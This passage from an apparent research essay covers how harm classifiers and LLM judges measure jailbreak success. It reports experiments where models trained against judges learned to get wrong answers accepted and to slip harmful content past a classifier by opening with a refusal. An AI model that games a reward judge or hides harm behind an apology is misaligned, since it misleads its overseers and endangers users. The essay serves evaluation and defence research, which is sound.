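| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43.0% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 44.9% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 26.5% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16.1% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 35.9% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 21.8% → 54% |

In the third row, acceptance rose by 34 points while accuracy fell by 8. At least 24 of every 100 answers were wrong but accepted before training (57 accepted minus at most 33 correct), and at least 66 were afterwards. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it, and average accuracy did not improve by more than 4 points at any checkpoint in any of the 12 pairs.

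The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The models hadn't found a special phrase that made the judges accept wrong answers. In nearly all the pairs, the wrong answers a judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected.

Poor results could also mean that the training method didn't work on models this small. To check, Wang repeated the training with the known answers as the reward and tested the models on 500 problems. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller model gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is too little to distinguish from no gain. The pair in the third row uses the smaller model, so that model's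 failure to improve can't be attributed to the judge. The judge may well have caused the fall to 25%, though, since accuracy was 32% after the same amount of training on correct answers.

The training data alone would have been misleading. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the accuracy of solutions sampled during training rose at first, which looks like learning. Wang checked four of these pairs after 50 steps and found that the models had mostly become less random. For example, the smaller model trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge gained 13 points when it sampled its answers at random, but only 0.4 points when it always chose the most likely next word. A jailbreak measurement that uses one random response per request could rise the same way without the model learning anything new.

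### Training can create non-invariance

In Wang's experiment, the error rates changed even though the judge and its threshold stayed fixed. Out of 75 wrong answers, the judge in the third row would have accepted about 20 before training and about 65 afterwards. This is a large violation of invariance across two groups, the model before training and the model after it.

As with partial and full compliance, a change in the mix of answers could explain some of this. Training may have removed the obviously wrong answers and left the subtly wrong ones, which the judge already tended to accept. Wang partly checked for this by looking at 324 problems that both models got wrong in every sample before training. The judges' false positives rose about as much on these problems as on the whole set, so a shift towards different problems doesn't explain the result. But the wrong answers to each problem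 could still have become closer to correct.

Under either explanation, error rates measured before training can't correct scores obtained after it. Judges with a higher AUROC before training did tend to be fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 pairs, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less, but size alone was a poor predictor across families. Wang measured how much of the available room for new false positives the training had used up. For three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

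One theory is that judge hacking is worst when the model is much more capable than its judge. In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner, which counts against the theory. However, 12 judge-model pairs are too few to separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of its advantage over the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did.

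Another judge shared only some of the errors that a model had learned to exploit. Wang took wrong answers that Qwen judges had accepted and gave them to a Llama judge that was not used in training. The Llama judge rarely accepted answers that had passed the smallest Qwen judge, but it sometimes accepted those that had passed the two larger ones. This is some reason to use a held-out classifier for the final measurement, although it may still share errors with the classifier used in training.

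The experiment covers one kind of problem, one judge prompt and one training method. The judges were much smaller than modern ones and had to answer without reasoning first. The training also left out a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The findings show that judge hacking can happen quickly with fluent, ordinary-looking answers, but the rates in the table shouldn't be applied to harm classifiers.

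### When a defender trains against the classifier

A defender who uses a harm classifier as a reward trains the model to lower the classifier's score. Suppose a model gives eight correct folds for a paper crane and the classifier flags the answer. Training can teach the model to refuse. If the classifier tends to miss folds that follow an apology or are hidden in a story, training can also teach the model to give the same folds in those ways. In item response theory, these evasions would raise the harm threshold at which the classifier flags the defended model's answers. The attack success rate would fall even though users could fold just as many cranes.

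*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards from Jev, a commercial judge that returns only the probability of a label. For harmful requests, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the response was harmful. For other requests, it favoured answers over refusals. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses for measurement only.

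Before any training, the researchers compared Jev's verdicts with human labels. Jev had passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with at least 93% confidence, and had never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence. These confident misses are the obvious errors for a model to exploit. Some systems send uncertain cases to a stronger judge, but they would not send it these confident misses.

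The researchers then tracked confident misses both as a share of the harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful requests. These shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model starts with 100 harmful responses, 10 of them confident misses, and training leaves 20 harmful responses, 5 of them confident misses. Confident misses rise from 10% to 25% of the harmful responses, although their number halves. If the judge catches all the other harmful responses, its true positive rate falls from 90% to 75%, so the comparison isn't invariant even though the training helped. The judge's labels would show an 83% drop in harmful responses, when the true drop is 80%.

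When Jev's probability was the reward, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became less common in all 11 runs, as judged by Qwen3Guard, and the fall was statistically significant in 7. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful requests. In most runs, however, they made up a larger share of the harmful responses that remained.

Other rewards produced more worrying results. The table shows the outcomes for Llama, with two runs for each reward. StrongREJECT scores range from 0 to 1.

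| Reward | HarmBench attack success rate | StrongREJECT score | Confidently passed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.7% | 0.018 | – |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 0.009, 0.013 | Fell |
| Jev's yes/no label | 16.3%, 16.7% | 0.021, 0.022 | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 0.046, 0.031 | Flat by Qwen3Guard, up by gpt-oss |

With Jev's yes/no label as the reward, confidently passed harm rose significantly in both runs, but the HarmBench classifier still showed a large drop in successful attacks. A developer who looked only at the HarmBench figure would have thought the training was an improvement. One likely reason for the difference is that a yes/no reward gives the model nothing extra for reducing a response's probability of harm from 49% to 1%. The rise was significant only on medical and mental-health requests, and there was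 no significant change on those when measured with gpt-oss.

The WildGuard runs come closest to the apologising model in the paper-crane example. By gpt-oss's labels, confidently passed harm rose in both runs, and the rise was significant in one, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful requests. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. The HarmBench attack success rate fell by more than three quarters in both runs, while the StrongREJECT score went up. No person checked these responses, so gpt-oss may have been the model that was wrong.

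The available human labels are a reason for caution about all the reference scores. Two annotators read 200 responses from late in two other Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Among the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had called unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final labels (interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The annotators often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.21), and they never both labelled the same response in this group harmful. Qwen3Guard's estimates of passed harm are therefore probably several times too high.

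An overestimate of this kind wouldn't matter for comparisons over time if Qwen3Guard's error rates stayed the same throughout training. Nobody measured whether they did, because all the human labels came from the last 50 steps. The WildGuard runs give a specific reason to doubt it, since a model that learns to put a refusal before a harmful answer could cause both the judge and the reference model to misclassify the response.

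Stronger judges may not solve this problem. In their final labels, the annotators marked ten confidently passed responses as harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one. Ten responses are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. The annotators also disagreed about them, so some may be borderline cases that a careful expert would also call safe.

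## Testing and using a classifier when models and attacks change

Comparing attack success rates on a new defence or a new attack requires an audit, in which people label responses from that comparison and the researcher measures the classifier's error rates against those labels. The order of the steps matters because a researcher who has already seen the results can easily bias several of the decisions.

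### Fixing the criterion and crossing the conditions

The first step is to define what counts as harmful. In the paper-crane example, labellers need written rules for whether an answer with only four of the eight folds counts, and whether a confident answer that produces a crumpled ball does. They should grade severity as well as recording yes or no. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of 45 questions for people who use language models as judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) advise defining the concept before choosing the tool. Otherwise, whatever the classifier happens to detect can become the definition of harm.

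The researcher should also decide in advance what difference in error rates would be too large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends registering the harm categories, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome.

The same requests then go to the base model and the defended model, each with and without the attack. The cut-off length and the number of tries should also match. An attack may produce a different prompt for each model, but the underlying requests must be the same, because a different mix of subjects could change the error rates by itself. FAR.AI's classifier, for example, had very different miss rates on biological and cyber requests.

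### Sampling flagged and unflagged responses

Flagged responses are often rare, so it makes sense to label a larger share of them than of unflagged ones, as long as every response has a known, non-zero chance of being selected for labelling. Suppose the defended model gives 1,000 responses under attack, and people label all the flagged ones and a random sixth of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
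|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 900 |
| Labelled by people | 100 | 150 |
| Harmful among those labelled | 40 | 3 |
| Harmless among those labelled | 60 | 147 |
| Weight | 1 | 6 |
| Estimated harmful in total | 40 | 18 |
| Estimated harmless in total | 60 | 882 |

Each labelled response is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so that it represents all the responses like it. Weighting lowers the TPR from 93% (40/43) to 69% (40/58) and the FPR from 29% (60/207) to 6.4% (60/942).

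*A Coin Flip for Safety* gave unflagged responses no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for their absence. The TPR depends on how many of these responses are harmful, even though, as the paper argued, nearly all are harmless and labelling them reveals few informative disagreements. In the table, three of the 150 sampled unflagged responses are harmful, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 5.7% for the harmful share of all unflagged responses. The TPR could then be between 44% and 92%, even if the count of flagged harmful responses is exact. A second classifier can help by identifying suspicious unflagged responses to sample more heavily, provided the rest still have some chance of selection.

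Labellers should see responses from all conditions in shuffled order, without the model's name or the classifier's verdict. They may still recognise a defended model by its style. Blinding can also be undone if model scores decide which labels are rechecked. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduce HAJailBench, which contains 11,100 human-labelled responses. They rechecked a label only when the scores from the first labeller, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek judge spanned more than two points on a ten-point scale. The second labellers didn't see the models' scores, but mistakes that the first labeller shared with both models stayed in the data. This favours GPT-4o, one of the judges under test. Also rechecking a random sample of the agreements would give an estimate of how many such mistakes remain.

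### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of telling an FPR of 5% from one of 15%, at the 5% significance level. The number of truly harmless responses needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.15 − 0.05)²

The 0.10 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 is the normal cutoff for a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 is the cutoff for 80% power. The numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.01, so n is about 140.

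The researcher can't know which responses are harmless before people label them. If 60% of the base model's responses are harmful, a random sample needs about 350 labels to include 140 harmless ones. If 10% of the defended model's responses are harmful, about 156 labels are enough, but only about 16 of those responses will be harmful. Telling a TPR of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 harmful responses per model, so measuring a well-defended model's TPR takes many more labels than measuring its FPR.

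These numbers hold only if the responses are independent. Responses to the same request tend to resemble each other, so Kaur recommends dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per request and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 140 harmless responses come from 14 requests with ten responses each and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 74. Using one response from each of 140 requests would make it much larger.

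A benchmark can also have too few prompts to compare models reliably, however good the classifier is. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test. The version of HarmBench that Kaur considers has 400 text behaviours, which gives 18.7% power even in a one-sided test, where fewer prompts are needed.

### Correcting the rates or withholding the comparison

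With labels from each condition, the researcher can estimate the TPR and FPR for each condition, with confidence intervals, and run the DIF regression described earlier on the severity grades. A non-significant result doesn't show that the error rates are equal. If the estimated FPR is 5% in each of two conditions, with 140 harmless responses per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±5 percentage points.

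Whether ±5 points is good enough depends on the claim. When a model is mostly harmless, a gap between two FPRs shifts the attack success rate by nearly the same amount. An uncertainty of 5 points could easily account for a defence appearing to lower the rate by 4 points, but not by 30.

If the intervals lie within the tolerance set in advance, the researcher can pool the labels and correct all the rates with the same values. If the error rates clearly differ, each condition needs a separate correction. If a separate correction gives an interval too wide to be useful, the researcher should withhold the comparison and report only what the labels show about each model.

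Fiedler similarly advises weakening the claim when the diagnostics look bad, instead of choosing the estimator with the most favourable result. In Fiedler's simulations of a poor judge, with a TPR − FPR of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the shared correction had more bias than no correction. Sharing a correction also saves less labour than it seems to, because checking whether it is justified requires labels from every model. The saving comes in later evaluations of models the researcher has already checked.

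### Combining a few human labels with many classifier labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels to remove the classifier's average error without estimating the TPR or FPR. The researcher has n responses with only a classifier label J, and m randomly chosen responses that also have a human label s. The estimate is

α̂ = (1/n) Σ J − (1/m) Σ (J − s)

Suppose the classifier flags 30% of 5,000 responses. In a separate random sample of 300, it flags 33%, while people judge 24% to be harmful. The classifier's rate is 9 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 9 points from 30% gives an estimate that 21% of responses are harmful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however poor the classifier, although a poor classifier makes it less precise.

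PPI++, the version described earlier, gives the classifier's labels less weight when they are less informative. If the true rate is 21%, the TPR 90% and the FPR 14%, an estimate from the 300 human labels alone has a margin of error of ±4.6 points. Plain PPI reduces the margin to ±4.2 points. PPI++ reduces it to ±3.5, about the same as using 525 human labels alone.

The sample with unequal weights allows a closely related calculation. The researcher averages the harmful shares of the flagged and unflagged responses, weighting each by its group's proportion of all responses. In the table above, this gives 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 2%, or 5.8%, compared with a measured attack success rate of 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports that an estimator built on this idea matches PPI++ for yes/no labels in large random samples, and that no other estimator does better under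 the same assumptions.

All of these methods need a fresh labelled sample from each condition, even when the classifier is invariant. Suppose its TPR is 90% and its FPR 10% on both models, and the true harm rates are 60% for the base model and 10% for the defended one. The classifier underestimates the base model's rate by 2 points, because missed harms outnumber false positives, but overestimates the defended model's rate by 8 points. A researcher who used the base model's labels to correct the defended model's rate would add 2 points to the measured 18% and report 20%, twice the true rate.

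The Rogan-Gladen correction would give exactly 10% here, but it fails when the error rates also change. Fiedler shows that PPI does not avoid this problem, because it becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction if researchers share labels between models and adjust the weight to remove the bias.

Sometimes the final estimate is more precise without the classifier. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels for the Rogan-Gladen correction with using them to count harmful responses directly. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If the false negative and false positive rates are equal and above about 15%, it is never more precise. A strong defence usually leaves a true rate below 17%, so counting is often the better choice. PPI++ mostly avoids this loss of precision.

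### When the classifier has guided an attack or a defence

When an attacker searches against a classifier, or a developer trains against it, its error rates may change during the run. The usual safeguard is a held-out classifier that plays no part in the search or training.

Scoring attacks with a held-out classifier helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the classifier used in the search. Suppose the target model never gives harmful answers, but the search finds a response to every request that the first classifier wrongly labels harmful. The held-out classifier has a false positive rate of 5% on ordinary responses and 40% on the responses the search found. Using it lowers the measured success rate from 100% to 40%, which is still far above the true rate of zero. Correcting for the 5% false positive rate would hardly change the 40%.

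Using a different model as the held-out classifier reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies judges that choose the better of two answers, found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, and an average of 0.24 across different models. A classifier is also no longer held out if researchers keep trying attacks and publish the one that scores best on it.

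The audit therefore needs human labels for flagged and unflagged responses from both the start and the end of the run. Labels from the start alone would have badly understated the errors of Wang's judges, and comparing the two sets shows whether harm rose as well as whether the classifier's errors did. If one flag in 500 tries counts as a success, the labellers also need to judge each request as a whole, as well as single responses.

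A more direct check is to run the complete attack, with the same search and the same number of tries, against a control model known to be harmless. Every output the classifier marks as a success is then a false positive. If the classifier is meant to detect usable content, a simple version of this check is to ask for instructions for an invented origami figure that nobody knows how to fold. The control must write like the real target, because almost any classifier would look good on a model that only refuses.

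Kaur's analysis shows why such a control is so valuable. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against one with acceptable risk. A failed campaign multiplies the odds of elevated risk by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth of their previous value, but if q₀ is 0.85 instead, they fall by only a third.

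By the same reasoning, a success multiplies the odds by q₁/q₀, which is 9 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. An attack success rate can be used to estimate q₁ but not q₀. If a search can always find a false positive, q₁ and q₀ are both close to 1, so a success provides almost no evidence. Kaur's values are illustrative, and q₀ is hard to estimate because this requires a model known to be acceptable. A whole campaign also counts as one independent trial, even if it contains 100 prompts that each build on the last.

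Missed harms also weaken a result in which the classifier finds no harmful outputs. Kaur notes that finding none across 520 independent prompts puts a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harm the classifier detects. If the classifier catches only 60% of harmful responses, the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.95%.

### Panels of classifiers and debates between judges

Using several classifiers seems like an obvious way to reduce errors, but the benefit is smaller than the number of classifiers suggests. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

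k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* puts its panel of ten at about 3.5 and points out that this applies to unanimous verdicts too.

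Neither panel judged harm, but earlier audits found that harm classifiers share errors, which suggests the same problem. A panel is in effect one new classifier with its own TPR and FPR, so it needs the same audit. Requiring every member to agree lowers the FPR, which helps against attacks with many tries, but also lowers the TPR. Disagreements within a panel are probably more useful for deciding which responses people should label.

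In a debate, the judges argue instead of voting. Lin and colleagues first screen out refusals, choose five safety issues relevant to the case and remove noise from the response. A "critic" then argues that the response is unsafe and a "defender" disputes this, for up to three rounds, before a judge gives a score. Their best version uses Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, for every role.

On HAJailBench, the debate had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 with the human labels, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4o as a single judge. The debate's estimated cost was 46% of GPT-4o's. Kappa was 0.57 with no debate rounds, 0.70 with one, 0.73 with three and 0.72 with five. ShieldGemma-9B, the best fine-tuned classifier tested, had a kappa of 0.35.

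This is good evidence that debate helps a small model, but weak evidence of invariance. A single kappa over all the attacks and models doesn't show whether error rates differ between them. The same model also plays every role, so if it can't recognise that a set of folds fails, neither side is likely to point it out. The system also labels short responses containing words such as "sorry" as safe before any debate starts, so it could miss a short harmful answer from a model that had learned to apologise first.

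The labels may be more useful than the debate. They cover 11 target models and 12 attack conditions, including plain requests, and people labelled responses regardless of any classifier's verdict. A researcher could use them to test whether a classifier's error rates change between attacks. The TPR would be hard to estimate for plain requests, because they succeeded only 4.9% of the time. If the responses are spread evenly over the conditions, only about 45 of the responses to plain requests are harmful. The set also has no pairs of the same model with and without a defence.

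### Retraining the classifier

Retraining a classifier on the errors found in an audit can improve it, but it also changes how the classifier measures harm. If the old version scored a base model at 40% in January and the new version scores a defended model at 30% in June, the difference could come from the defence, the retraining or both.

Researchers can fix much of this by saving every response and rescoring the old ones with the new version. The human labels remain useful too, because Fiedler's corrections need no new ones when only the judge changes, as long as the new judge scores the same labelled responses. But labels used to retrain the classifier can't also be used to test it, so researchers must set some aside from the start.

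Rescoring with a new version of the classifier doesn't make old and new attacks fully comparable. An attack that exploited the old version's mistakes will look weaker under the new one, while an attack built against the new version benefits from mistakes that nobody has found yet. A fair comparison requires human labels for the outputs of both attacks, or rerunning each attack's search against the same classifier.

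### What to report

Existing reports often leave out basic counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of responses judged harmful. Readers can estimate how many prompts ever produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one yes/no harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.

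Three proposed standards each cover part of what an audit should publish. Kaur's template includes the unit of analysis, the exact counts, the correlation between responses to related prompts, and the success rates on control models, but not the classifier's TPR and FPR. Fiedler's checklist includes both rates, with intervals, and the difference in TPR − FPR between models. Chehbouni and colleagues ask for the judge's exact version, date of access, settings and full prompt, and for results broken down by group. They also criticise researchers for assuming that a judge validated in one setting will work in another. They based their list of questions on earlier literature and did not test whether answering them makes evaluations more accurate.

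An audit of a harm classifier should also report how likely flagged and unflagged responses each were to be selected, and the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each condition. Readers can then redo every calculation above.

### The case for one fixed classifier

Auditing the classifier for every new defence takes a lot of work, and there are good reasons to keep using one fixed classifier without those audits. At the prices Lin and colleagues used, scoring all 11,100 HAJailBench responses with GPT-4o would cost about $10, far less than paying people to read them. Others can also repeat the measurement years later if the classifier is a frozen open model. When every paper uses its own judge, readers can't tell whether a new attack is stronger or its judge labels responses as harmful more readily.

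The argument from a common scale is the most persuasive of these, but it depends on invariance. If a fixed classifier's errors differ between two models enough to rank them in the wrong order, repeating the measurement will give the same wrong order.

Some uses don't need equal error rates. A fixed classifier works well for finding responses for people to read and for raising an alarm when a model's flag rate suddenly changes between versions. It can also support a comparison when the difference is too large for plausible errors to explain. Suppose the researcher is confident that the TPR is at least 50% and the FPR at most 10% in every condition. If the measured attack success rate falls from 90% to 2%, the true rate was at least 89% before and is at most 4% now. If the measured rate falls from 45% to 35%, the true rate was between 39% and 90% before and is between 28% and 70% now, so it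 may have risen.

Those limits on error rates also need evidence, because deliberately flawed answers have pushed the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate close to 100%. But checking that an error rate stays below 10% takes far fewer labels than showing that two error rates are equal. If a classifier produces no false positives on 30 randomly chosen harmless responses, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is just under 10%.
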